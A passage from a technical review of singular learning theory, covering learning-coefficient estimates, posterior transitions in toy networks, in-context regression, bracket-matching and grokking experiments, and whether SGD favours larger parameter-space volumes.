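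### When the posterior changes from pentagon to hexagon

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at several dataset sizes to find out when the hexagon's lower loss outweighs its higher λ. They used ten datasets at each size and six sampling chains per dataset, and classified each sample by the number of corners its arrows formed and the number of positive biases. The most probable solution changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples.

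This appears to agree very well with the prediction of 601 given earlier, but that prediction leaves out a factor of one half. Their likelihood is proportional to exp(−½ · squared error), so the loss that enters the posterior is half the squared error in the table. With the half included, the changeover is where

n · 0.02055 / 2 = 1.5 · log n + 2.75

Here 0.02055 is the difference in squared error, 1.5 is the coefficient gap, and 2.75 is the logarithm of about 16, the factor by which the prior favours the pentagon. The solution is n ≈ 1,317, about twice the observed value. Without the prior term, the solution is about 1,010.

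The remaining constants can account for the difference. The loss curves only gently around both solutions, so constraining three more weights reduces the hexagon's volume less than 1.5 · log n implies. The second derivatives at both solutions add 4.3 to the hexagon's log odds. The number of arrangements hardly matters, since the six inputs can form a pentagon in 144 ways and a hexagon in 120. With these corrections, the changeover is predicted at about 830 examples if the pentagon's three spare weights are completely free.

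But these three weights are not completely free, because the loss rises if the spare arrow is too long or its bias is not negative enough. Only about 1.4% of draws from the prior give them values that leave the loss exactly unchanged. Counting only those draws would move the changeover down to about 220 examples. Values just outside the free range raise the loss only slightly, so the right figure lies between 220 and 830. The observed changeover also falls between these two figures. If the half were left out of the same calculation, even the upper figure would be only about 415.

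The agreement with 601 therefore probably comes from two omissions that happen to cancel. The experiment confirms that the posterior shifts from a solution with a low λ to one with a lower loss as the data accumulate, but it doesn't confirm the coefficient gap of 1.5 with any precision, because the constants alone can move the changeover by hundreds of examples.

The comparison is also limited to a narrow range of dataset sizes. Below 400 examples, many samples lie too far from any known solution to classify reliably. At 4,000 examples, most of the sampler's chains started near the pentagon with a positive bias and rarely left, so the proportion of hexagons mainly reflected where the chains began.

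### Opposing staircases in training

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started from a square of four arrows with a little noise added, so that training would pass through solutions with a high loss. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and each plateau matched one of the known solutions. About a quarter of 30 runs moved from one of these solutions to another at least once.

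The estimated λ jumped up at every transition as the loss fell. In one run, the network moved from a square with one positive bias to a pentagon, and the loss fell from 0.104 to 0.069. Separate estimates of λ for these two solutions were 5.8 and 7.7. A second set of 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior at 100 examples, showed the same general pattern. The estimates were sometimes negative for the most degenerate solutions, but their order was still correct.

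From this pattern Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever training moves a network from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same change at some dataset size. If the constants are ignored, a transition that lowers the loss has such an antecedent exactly when λ rises. After including the prior's contribution, they found probable antecedents for all the observed transitions except two, for which the analysis was inconclusive. Both involved squares with several large negative biases, where the predicted change in the posterior comes at so few examples that small errors in λ or the constants could remove it.

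The converse of the hypothesis does not hold, because the posterior's clearest transition, from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared in Chen and colleagues' SGD runs. From the pentagon, SGD moved to the variant with a positive bias. The researchers suggest that training may miss a posterior transition because the two regions are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier, or because the transition is very unlikely at any one step. These obstacles would matter for training because a run has to move from one region to the other, while a sampler that visits both can compare their sizes.

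A later replication by Neubauer and Assis suggests what keeps networks from reaching the hexagon. They reproduced the original results, then trained about 4,000 networks on inputs ranging from one active feature at a time to several. Their features were always 0 or 1, so their losses aren't directly comparable with those above. When only one or very few features were active, the hexagon had the lowest loss, but networks that started from noisy squares rarely found it. Many had a "dead" output with a small arrow and a large negative bias. A ReLU that is off for every example receives no gradient, so training can't revive it. In a few extra runs, a step size ten times as large found hexagons more often. The solution training reaches therefore depends on the step size as well as on the loss and λ.

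Neubauer and Assis also found that solutions with a lower loss tended to have a higher estimated λ. At one intermediate density of active features, for example, the noisy-square run with the highest loss had the lowest estimate, and the run with the lowest loss had the highest estimate. They warn that only comparisons at the same density are meaningful.

The staircase pattern is less regular in transformers. Hoogland et al., in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimated λ through the training of a language model and a regression model. They divided training into periods of rising or falling λ, which coincided with changes in the models' behaviour and internal structure. During two late stages in the regression model, λ fell and many internal weights shrank to zero, while behaviour on ordinary inputs stayed about the same. Lower loss therefore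 doesn't always come with a higher λ, and a network can become simpler late in training.

### Two ways to do regression from examples

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* examines a choice between two algorithms in a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights, trained on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). Each y is a weighted sum of the eight numbers in its x, plus noise with variance 0.125. The eight coefficients, together called the task, are the same throughout a sequence but hidden from the network. At each position, the network has to predict y from the new x and the earlier pairs.

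The tasks in the training data come from a fixed list of M tasks, which the researchers drew at random from a bell-shaped distribution. A network can exploit this in a way known as dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. It keeps the whole list in its weights and checks how well each task fits the pairs so far. Each task receives a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors) / (2 · 0.125))

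and the prediction uses the weighted average of the tasks. No other predictor has a lower expected loss on the training distribution, but dMMSE does badly on tasks that aren't on the list.

The alternative is ridge regression, which does not use the list. It chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared errors on the pairs so far plus a small penalty on large coefficients. This would be the best method if every sequence had a new task drawn from the bell-shaped distribution, and it works equally well on old and new tasks. The two methods differ most early in a sequence. After four pairs, ridge regression has information about only four of the eight directions in the task, while dMMSE can usually pick the right task from a list of 128.

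The researchers trained one network for each of 24 values of M. Every network started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps. They compared each network's predictions with those of both algorithms and measured its loss on new tasks to see which algorithm it resembled.

| Tasks in the list (M) | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The network went straight to dMMSE |
| 6 and 8 | It moved partway toward ridge, then to dMMSE |
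| 16 to 128 | It came to resemble ridge, then changed to dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | It resembled ridge, then ended between the two |
| 362 and above | It came to resemble ridge and stayed there |

In the middle range, the loss on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose again as the network specialized, a pattern called transient ridge. That loss was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128 tasks. Three smaller transformers behaved similarly, though the value of M at which ridge became permanent rose slightly with network size.

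### The coefficients of ridge and dMMSE

The proposed explanation is the same trade-off as for the polygons. A longer list takes more weights to store, so the λ of dMMSE should rise with M. Knowing the list also helps less as M grows, because a longer list drawn from the bell-shaped distribution more closely resembles the distribution itself. With a short list, dMMSE should have both the lower loss and the lower λ, and ridge should never appear. With a list of intermediate length, ridge should have the lower λ and dMMSE the lower loss, so ridge should appear first and dMMSE later. With a very long list, the loss gap is so small that training might end before the change to dMMSE.

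The measured losses fit this account. The researchers used SGLD to estimate λ for the fully trained networks. The estimate for dMMSE was below the one for ridge at small M, but it rose with M and crossed the ridge value at about the list length where transient ridge began. The dMMSE estimate stopped rising above M = 32, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that the networks may only have approximated dMMSE for longer lists.

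This comparison has several weaknesses. The ridge coefficient comes from the network trained with unlimited tasks, because a network trained with a list of 32 tasks doesn't stay near ridge long enough to settle there and be measured. Since λ depends on the data distribution, ridge might have a different coefficient on the 32-task data. The final networks with short task lists were also the ones whose sampling chains had not fully settled. If the loss in those chains was still rising, the estimates for dMMSE are too low and the true crossing point is at a smaller M.

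The sampling was also coarse. The effective number of examples, nβ, was only 30, so an estimate of λ corresponds to an average excess loss of λ/30 among the sampled weights. If the estimate is above 3.75, the typical sampled network has an excess loss larger than the noise in the data (0.125) and may no longer carry out either algorithm accurately.

The researchers also estimated λ during training. For some of the shorter lists in the middle range, the estimate jumped at about the time the network shifted from ridge toward dMMSE, as the trade-off predicts. For longer lists the jump was smaller or absent. λ declined in all the networks late in training, which may have hidden the jump.

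### How far the trade-off explains the timing

The free energy formula predicts the order of events better than their timing. With 128 tasks, the network was closest to ridge after about 15 million training sequences. By itself, dMMSE's advantage after four pairs puts its loss, averaged over the 16 predictions, at least about 0.2 below ridge's. If each sequence counted as one example in the formula, ridge would need a λ about 180,000 lower than dMMSE's to stay more probable for that long. With nβ = 30, a λ estimate of that size would mean an average excess loss of 6,000, but a network that always predicts zero has a loss of only about 8.

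The posterior for 15 million sequences should therefore have changed to dMMSE long before the trained network did. The researchers claim only that training qualitatively resembles Bayesian updating, and write that the principle governing training is still unknown. A simpler possibility is that the network takes longer to learn a list of 128 tasks than to learn a general method, regardless of the volumes of the two regions.

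The formula also predicts that dMMSE is eventually preferred to ridge for any finite list of tasks, yet networks trained on 362 or more tasks never moved away from ridge. The researchers consider four explanations but don't reach a conclusion. The network may be too small to store the list accurately enough, or training may have been too short. The network may also lose its ability to change when many of its weights collapse late in training, or training may follow different rules from the posterior. The explanation based on the formula also assumes that the constants and other lower-order terms cancel between the two algorithms, which would have been badly wrong for the pentagon and hexagon.

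It is also uncertain whether the trained networks implement these algorithms. The evidence is mostly that the networks and the algorithms make similar predictions on sequences from the training distribution, and the researchers didn't examine how the networks compute their predictions internally. They also point out that the solutions that influence training partway through may not be the ones where it ends.

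In both experiments, wherever two solutions compete, the one with the higher λ has the lower loss. The experiments therefore test whether networks end up in a more complex solution when it fits better. Ranking mechanisms with the same training loss requires a different test, of whether networks end up in the solution with the lower λ when both fit equally well. The pentagon variant and the hexagon can't provide that test either, because they have equal coefficients but different losses.

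The transformer researchers acknowledge a related gap. A trade-off in which λ rises as the loss falls cannot explain grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and later changes to a simpler solution with lower λ and the same loss. They suggest that the lower-order terms in the free energy might explain it.

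## What was measured when competing algorithms had equal training loss?

Comparing two algorithms at equal training loss requires a task that both can solve perfectly, such as bracket matching or modular addition.

### Counting or nesting

In the bracket task, a network reads a string of up to 40 opening and closing brackets and decides whether it is well formed. It could check that every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match, as in "(()())". Or it could check only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, but then it would wrongly accept "())(".

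Li and colleagues trained networks on bracket strings that could be classified by either of two rules, checking the nesting or only counting the brackets. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so both rules classified every training string correctly. The test used strings left out of training, such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. A network that checks nesting rejects all of them and scores 100%, while a network that only counts accepts all of them and scores 0%.

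The experiment used 270 transformers with one to three layers and different settings and random seeds. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data. Their answers on the test strings formed one cluster for each rule, plus a small third cluster of one-layer networks that accepted any string starting with an opening bracket. These one-layer networks can't have relied on that shortcut in training, because it gets half of the ill-formed training strings wrong. Behavior on unusual inputs therefore doesn't always show which algorithm a network uses on ordinary ones.

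Weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers and the nesting rule more common in networks with two. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simpler depends on such settings, so a ranking of the two rules by volume would apply to only one architecture at a time.

Networks that follow the nesting rule also differ internally. Many have attention heads that track the places where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Some of these heads always attend to such places, while others do so only if closing brackets also outnumber opening ones at the end of the string. When the researchers forced all heads to attend equally to every position, test accuracy fell in networks with the first kind of head and rose in networks with the second. The set of weights that follow the nesting rule therefore probably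 contains several mechanisms.

### Choosing strings that favor one rule

Wang and Murfet used this task to test whether λ affects which rule networks learn. At equal loss, the posterior favors the rule with lower λ, so changing the data to raise one rule's λ should make networks learn that rule less often. They call this approach patterning, which means working out what training data would produce a desired internal structure.

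To find suitable strings, they calculated susceptibilities for the whole network instead of for single components. They drew weights near a trained network with SGLD, as one does to estimate λ, and recorded two losses for each draw: the average loss over the training distribution, L(w), and the loss on one particular string x, ℓₓ(w). The susceptibility of x is

χₓ = −Cov( L(w) − L(w*), ℓₓ(w) − L(w) )

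where Cov is the covariance across the draws. Giving x more weight in the data makes the posterior avoid weights that do badly on x. If those weights do well on average, avoiding them raises the average excess loss, and χₓ is positive. The estimate of λ is proportional to the average excess loss, so Wang and Murfet take a positive χₓ to mean that more copies of x would raise λ.

Each string has one susceptibility near networks that count and another near networks that check nesting. To favor nesting, one wants the smallest change to the data that raises λ for counting and lowers it for nesting. If the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large, the answer is to change each string's weight in proportion to

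χₓ(counting) − χₓ(nesting)

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 of the earlier networks. For each string, they compared the average susceptibility in the three networks with the highest test accuracy (about 91%) to the average in the three with the lowest (between 0% and 11%).

The ill-formed strings that most favored counting typically consisted of a well-formed string followed by two extra closing brackets, which Wang and Murfet call "almost nested". "Almost equal" strings were at the other extreme. In these, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the string as opening brackets. Some well-formed strings were slightly more extreme than these, but they had no clear pattern, so Wang and Murfet did not use them. Both rules reject every almost-nested and almost-equal string, so adding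 these strings gives a network no direct evidence about which rule is right.

The original training set had 100,000 well-formed and 100,000 ill-formed strings. Wang and Murfet made two modified versions of it. In one, they replaced 36,600 ill-formed strings with 18,300 almost-nested strings, each included twice. In the other, they removed 67,100 ill-formed strings and added 19,000 almost-equal strings, each included four times. They estimated λ for 15 existing networks on all three sets, then trained 100 new networks on each set, using ten initializations and ten orderings of the data.

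| Training set | Estimated λ of counting networks | Estimated λ of nesting networks | Mean test accuracy of 100 new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | almost unchanged | much higher | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | lower | lower by much more | 0.497 |

As planned, the almost-nested strings raised the estimated λ of the nesting networks, and all 100 new networks learned to count. The almost-equal strings were meant to raise λ for counting but lowered it for both rules. Because λ fell further for nesting, the gap between the two rules still moved in the intended direction, and more networks learned to check nesting.

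### Whether the learning coefficient explains the shift

Wang and Murfet's argument depends on how the coefficients changed. λ could rank the two rules only if the counting rule also had the lower coefficient on the original data, where most networks learned to count.

The proportions are also hard to reconcile with large coefficient gaps. A mean accuracy of 0.310 means roughly one network in three learned nesting. With 200,000 strings, equal losses and equal constants, posterior odds of two to one correspond to a coefficient gap of 0.06. If the almost-equal strings had shifted the gap by 1, the odds would have changed by a factor of 200,000. They changed in the predicted direction, but only by a factor of two or three.

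Two networks that classify every string correctly can still differ in loss if one gives slightly more confident answers. Even a small difference could also matter, since at this dataset size a loss gap of 0.00006 per string would offset a coefficient gap of 1.

A more basic problem is that changing how often strings appear shouldn't change the true λ of a perfect solution. If a network has zero loss on every string, the total loss near that network is a weighted sum of nonnegative losses, so reweighting the strings can only multiply the total by a factor between two positive constants. Like a change of coordinates, this can alter the constant c in the volume law but not λ or the multiplicity. In the first modified set, almost-nested strings became roughly 70 times as common and other ill-formed strings about a third less common, so the loss at any nearby parameter setting would change by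 a factor between about 0.6 and 70.

Real networks don't reach exactly zero loss, but the estimates could still have changed mainly because the curvature changed. With Wang and Murfet's sampler settings (nβ = 100 and γ = 500), a direction with curvature 5 adds 0.25 to the estimate of λ and one with curvature 0.1 adds 0.01, although each should add 0.5. Making a shallow direction steeper therefore raises the estimate even if the true λ stays the same. The networks were also trained on the original strings, so they may not have been at a minimum of the loss on the modified sets.

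The susceptibilities have a similar weakness. They account for how the sampled weights would move if the data changed, but still score those weights with the original loss. For a bowl-shaped loss with one weight, counting a string more heavily when its loss is steeper than average narrows the bowl, so the sampled weights stay closer to the minimum. The average excess loss on the original data falls and χₓ is negative, yet λ is still 1/2. This could be one reason the almost-equal strings had an unintended effect. Wang and Murfet suggest another, that the method assumes very small changes to the data and theirs were large.

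The experiment could still be evidence about volume, because the posterior depends on c as well as λ. If the loss around a solution with λ = 10 became 70 times as steep in every direction, its volume at a given tolerance would fall by a factor of 70¹⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁸.

The retraining results could have an explanation other than volume. An almost-nested string breaks the nesting rule only at its last two brackets, so a partly learned nesting check might often miss the fault. That could push networks toward counting early in training, before any has a complete solution. One could test this by adding strings that slow the learning of one rule but leave the volumes of the finished solutions nearly unchanged.

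Wang and Murfet's experiment with the repeated-text circuit supports the narrower conclusion that susceptibilities can identify the data a mechanism needs. When they ignored the loss on the words and symbols that their measurements linked to the circuit, it almost entirely failed to form. When they quadrupled the weight of that loss, models often developed three of the attention heads that continue repeated text, instead of the usual one or two. But models without the circuit had a higher loss on ordinary text, so the experiment didn't compare equally good solutions.

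### From memorizing to generalizing

Grokking, the late change from memorizing to applying a general rule, allows a comparison within a single network. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studied it using arithmetic on a clock with 53 positions instead of 7. The network had 1,024 hidden units, each of which squares a weighted sum of its inputs. It trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

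Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for a long time. The estimated λ rose to a peak during this delay, then fell as the network began to generalize, although training accuracy barely changed. The pattern was similar for other clock sizes, network widths, learning rates and weight decay settings. Higher learning rates led to a lower peak in λ and a shorter delay.

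We would expect this if memorization has a higher λ than the general rule. The researchers also tracked the sum of the loss's curvatures, which rose and fell with the estimated λ until generalization was complete. The fall in the estimate during that period could therefore come from gentler curvature instead of a change in the exponent. Later, the total curvature rose again while the estimated λ continued to fall, so curvature doesn't explain the whole decline.

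The size of λ is also uncertain because the sampler's settings can change the estimate by orders of magnitude, so the researchers interpreted only relative changes. In addition, λ is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network that is still moving from memorization to generalization may not be at one.

### What the formulas predict for clock arithmetic

The researchers also derived formulas for the two solutions, and with their own network's dimensions these give the opposite order.

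For the generalizing solution, each hidden unit has 106 incoming weights and 53 outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing weights by four leaves the unit's contribution unchanged, so only 158 of the 159 possible changes to its weights have an effect. If all the units contribute independently, λ is half the total number of effective changes:

½ · 1,024 · 158 = 80,896

For the memorizing solution, the researchers assumed that training had hardly moved the incoming weights. They froze these at their random starting values and let only the outgoing weights vary. This gives a λ between about 2,783 and 27,136. The upper figure is the right one for this network, because its 1,024 random units produce 1,024 independent patterns over the roughly 1,124 training pairs. Each pattern has one outgoing weight for each of the 53 outputs, so

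λ = ½ · 1,024 · 53 = 27,136

By these formulas, the generalizing solution has about three times the λ of the memorizing one. But the researchers say 80,896 is only a reference value, and λ would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct units. Each unit in use adds 79 to λ, so the generalizing solution would have the lower λ if it used at most 343 units.

That calculation assumes the remaining units add nothing to λ, but idle units also add to it. In this network, a single idle unit adds about 26 if nothing else can offset its effect. Many idle units together add less than the sum of their separate contributions, as in the tanh example, but the formula doesn't give the size of the difference.

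The final estimate of λ rose in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width generalized. The researchers infer that a wide network's solution isn't just a narrow network's solution with spare units added. The experiments make it harder to assume that most units are idle, although the number in use could still grow with width while remaining a small fraction of the total.

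The two formulas aren't really comparable, because the one for memorization freezes two thirds of the weights and so leaves out any effect they could have on the loss. A fair comparison would let all the weights vary in both solutions.

Such a comparison must also account for the number of outputs. The complete table for the clock has 53³ = 148,877 outputs, so at most that many independent changes to them are possible, but the formula for the generalizing solution gives 161,792. The formula assumes that the data can distinguish every quadratic function of the inputs. In this task, however, each input contains exactly one first number and one second number, so two different first numbers never occur together.

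The training pairs have about 59,600 outputs, so at an exact fit, half the number of independent changes to those outputs can't exceed about 29,800. A memorizing network with no special structure would probably reach this limit, since it has far more weights than training outputs. A generalizing network could reach it too, which would produce the same kind of tie that Lžičař found in ordinary networks trained on a smaller clock. The generalizing solution has a lower λ only if its structure provides extra freedom, for example through duplicated or unused units. The evidence that it does comes from the sampling estimates, not from the formulas.

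### Free energy and the time to generalize

If networks switch from memorization to the general rule because the rule occupies more parameter volume, the difference in free energy might help predict how long the switch takes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested this by training 500 networks on arithmetic modulo 53. Only 168 of them made the switch, known as grokking, during training. For these networks, the researcher estimated λ before and after the switch and compared the change in free energy with the logarithm of the delay. The two were only weakly related.

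A lower λ also doesn't reliably show which network has learned the general rule when the networks have different architectures. In an informal experiment on fitting a wave, the same researcher compared a wide ReLU network that memorized the data with a small wave-based model that generalized. The memorizing network had the lower estimated λ, apparently because it had so many redundant weights. This doesn't contradict the odds formula, which compares solutions within one weight space.

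### Networks trained to generalize badly

Scherlis and Belrose compared volumes instead of learning coefficients. They trained image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For some networks, they added a term to the loss that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of images. These "poisoned" networks still reached a low loss on the ordinary training images but did worse on new ones.

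The poisoned network had the larger estimated volume for much of training. It had the smaller one only after about 30,000 steps, around the time its loss on new images began to diverge strongly from its loss on the poison images. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the early result to slower initial learning under poisoning, since a network that has learned less constrains fewer weights. Later, they argue, the poisoned network overfits, which constrains more of its weights. The early comparison doesn't contradict the volume hypothesis, because the poisoned network also had a higher loss on the training images at that stage.

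Scherlis and Belrose also measured the two networks' volumes at the end of training on ordinary training images, where the networks behaved almost identically. The poisoned network still had the smaller volume, so the measurement could detect a difference in training without images that revealed it. The estimates are lower bounds of unknown accuracy, but the order was the same with and without preconditioning.

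However, the two networks were trained on different problems. The poisoned network had the additional requirement of giving particular kinds of answers on extra images, so its smaller volume is unsurprising. The result supports the idea that volume reflects how much a network has to encode, but it doesn't show that ordinary training avoids bad solutions because they occupy little volume.

The measurement also covers only the neighborhood of one network, and there are many more ways to generalize badly than to generalize well. With ten categories and 1,000 extra images, there are 9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵⁴, ways to get every image wrong. Even if each has a small volume, their total volume could be large. Finding out whether good generalization occupies more of weight space than bad generalization would require adding up the volumes of all these solutions, including any too rare for training to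 find.

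## Does gradient descent favour the larger region?

Even perfect measurements of volume would predict which mechanism a network learns only if the outcome of training depends on volume. The idea that it does is known as the "volume hypothesis", but researchers use that name for several different claims.

### Versions of the hypothesis

In the strong version, training samples the Bayesian posterior. Two solutions with equal loss would then appear in proportion to their volumes, and the odds formula would apply directly to trained networks. Scherlis and Belrose doubt this version but endorse a weaker one that holds only between basins. A basin is the set of starting weights from which training flows into the same low-loss region. In the weaker version, training may favour some parts of a region over others, but the total probability of ending up in that region should still be proportional to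 the prior volume of its neighbourhood.

They also split the odds between two regions A and B into two terms:

log odds = log (volume of A / volume of B) + log (density of A / density of B)

The density is the factor by which training has multiplied a region's initial probability. If the strong version were true, the second term would be zero at equal loss. A weaker version only requires the first term to be larger than the second.

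Even the looser version requires a strong assumption. If training reliably reached the region around the trained Pythia 31M, it would have multiplied that region's minute initial probability by an enormous factor, and the factor for a rival region could be just as large. Suppose one region has 10¹⁰ times the volume of the other. The difference in volume determines which region is favoured only if the two factors, written as powers of ten, have exponents that differ by less than 10 out of hundreds of millions.

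In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis that networks that generalize well occupy far more volume in weight space than networks that fit the training data but generalize badly. This could be true even if volume had no effect on which network training finds. To rank mechanisms by volume, we need to know that training is more likely to find networks in larger regions.

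### Descent without noise

Scherlis and Belrose show how gradient descent departs from the posterior in the simplest case, a bowl-shaped loss with tiny steps and no noise. Suppose the excess loss in some direction is ½hw² and the starting weights have a variance of 1. After training for time t, the variance in that direction is e^(−2ht). With h = 1 in one direction and h = 0.01 in another, the variances at t = 5 are about 0.00005 and 0.9, a ratio of 20,000 that keeps growing exponentially with training time. In the posterior for 1,000 examples, the ratio would be only 91.

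This mismatch is within one basin, so it doesn't refute the weaker hypothesis. But noise-free gradient descent can also reach different basins with odds that differ from the posterior's, because it ends in whichever region is downhill from its starting point. Take a single weight that starts anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability, and a loss with two zero-loss minima on either side of a peak at 0. Half of all runs end at each minimum. If the curvature at the left minimum is 100 times that at the right one, the posterior odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of the right one. With 100 such independent weights, the posterior odds are 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the solution with every weight on the right over the one with every weight on the left, but gradient descent finds the two equally often.

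The weaker hypothesis therefore holds only if large low-loss regions have correspondingly large basins. Scherlis and Belrose propose checking this by estimating the volume of starting weights that lead to a given final behaviour.

### Noise that follows the curvature

Noise might bring gradient descent closer to the posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analysed SGD with a constant step size, which approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the points it visits approximate samples from the posterior near that optimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) stated that SGD would behave like a posterior sampler, at a temperature set by its noise, if the noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction. At the right temperature, SGD would then sample each minimum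 in proportion to Z, the posterior sum over that minimum's region.

Real SGD noise doesn't meet this condition. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, treat SGD as exact descent on a loss surface that changes with every batch. Based on measurements, they assume that the noise is roughly proportional to the curvature. In a sharply curved direction, the stronger noise offsets the stronger pull toward the minimum. With small steps, the variance settles at about ηγ/2 in every clearly curved direction, where η is the step size and γ is the strength of the noise. In the posterior, by contrast, a direction with 100 times the curvature would have about a hundredth of the variance.

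The weights never settle along nearly flat directions. Their variance there keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, so their final values depend partly on when training stops. Ignashin and colleagues found the same division between confined and drifting directions in vision and language models. They also cite earlier work in which noise of this kind helped SGD escape sharp minima. Such noise could make SGD favour flat regions, but there is no reason to expect it to do so in the same proportions as the posterior.

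Moving between regions can also take far too long. SGLD samples the posterior in principle, but Scherlis and Belrose point out that this would take unrealistically long for a large network. Suppose a barrier of 0.01 in loss per example separates two regions. With 10,000 examples, the total barrier is 100, and the typical time to cross it scales roughly with e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. A real run visits few regions, and which ones depends on where it starts, as with the noisy squares that rarely became hexagons.

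### Getting stuck where the learning coefficient is low

The analyses above mostly assume a bowl-shaped loss. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to describe SGD near degenerate solutions instead. They compare the weights to a particle diffusing through a porous material, in which the learning coefficient λ describes the shape of the pores. In their small-scale model, the time to pass through a neighbourhood is proportional to ε^λ, where ε is the loss tolerance, if other factors are equal. At ε = 0.01, lowering λ by 1 multiplies this time by 100. SGD would spend more time in regions with a low λ, which would favour the same solutions as the posterior.

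Hennick and De Baerdemacker conclude that SGD settles into a version of the posterior distorted by how easily SGD can reach each part of parameter space. To test this, they trained many identical small networks to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, and sampled the posterior with SGLD. SGD's solutions concentrated at lower values of λ, but not in the same proportions as the posterior's. After a correction for accessibility, the two distributions almost coincided. However, they chose a length scale in the correction by checking how well different values matched the SGD runs. The derivation also assumes that λ is nearly constant across the region being considered, which is false when comparing two mechanisms with different coefficients.

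Their own measurements show that a trained network may explore very little. In ordinary diffusion, the distance travelled grows as the square root of the number of steps, an exponent of 0.5. They measured an exponent of 0.49 for a language model with 33 million weights, but only 0.004 for the image network ResNet18. With an exponent of 0.004, ten times as many steps would move the weights only 1% farther. A network that moves so slowly has little chance of sampling regions in proportion to their volume.

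### Training against random guessing

We can also compare trained networks with random ones that fit the same data, without analysing the training dynamics. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment on two-class tasks, usually stopping once a network classified every training example correctly. They defined a network's function by its predictions on a test set and counted how often training found each function. They then estimated how often a random network that fits the training data would have the same function, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that random networks approach as their width goes to infinity.

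The two probabilities agreed well for several architectures and datasets, and for variants of SGD such as Adam. The posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found functions near the top of that range. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the posterior largely determines which functions SGD finds, with smaller effects from the optimizer and batch size. This is still the best evidence for the strong hypothesis, but it concerns functions rather than mechanisms. Each function's probability adds up the volumes of all the mechanisms that compute it, so training could match the posterior on functions without favouring the larger-volume mechanism when two compute the same function.

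Chiang and colleagues avoided the infinite-width approximation with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. They reported that these networks generalized about as well as SGD-trained networks with similar loss. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement to a poor choice of starting weights. They used each method to fit 2,000 networks to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. But those weights were so large that the loss was already tiny when the network first got every label right, and SGD practically stopped there. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check did no better than before, because rescaling a ReLU layer doesn't change which class the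 network picks.

SGD keeps lowering the loss after the network gets all the training labels right, so its networks can fit the data better than those from guess and check. Peleg and Hein therefore also tested SGD networks after a single pass through the data, when their losses (adjusted for the scale of the weights) were similar to those from guess and check. SGD still generalized better.

Making the networks wider helped SGD but hardly affected guess and check, while making them deeper hurt both. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved for a simple setting that guess and check gets worse with width. This was the first case in which guess and check was proved inferior to gradient descent. The paper also proved that guess and check improves with depth, so the effect of depth evidently depends on the kind of network.

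Guess and check is feasible only for a few dozen examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, went up to 600 by using networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1. They ran a random walk that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. From the required amount of avoidance, they could work out how many networks have each combination. The slowest case took 645 hours. They then compared the most common test accuracy among perfect fits with the accuracy from gradient descent. These are the results for their basic network, with about 76,000 weights:

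| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap generally narrows with more data. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's result with work by Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and found that typical low-loss networks often generalize at least as well as those trained with SGD.

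A narrowing gap in accuracy is weak evidence that training follows volume, because any successful method moves toward the same answers given enough data. The ratio of errors did not shrink consistently. On digits, the random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent when both had 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both had 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

### Equal accuracy and adaptive optimizers

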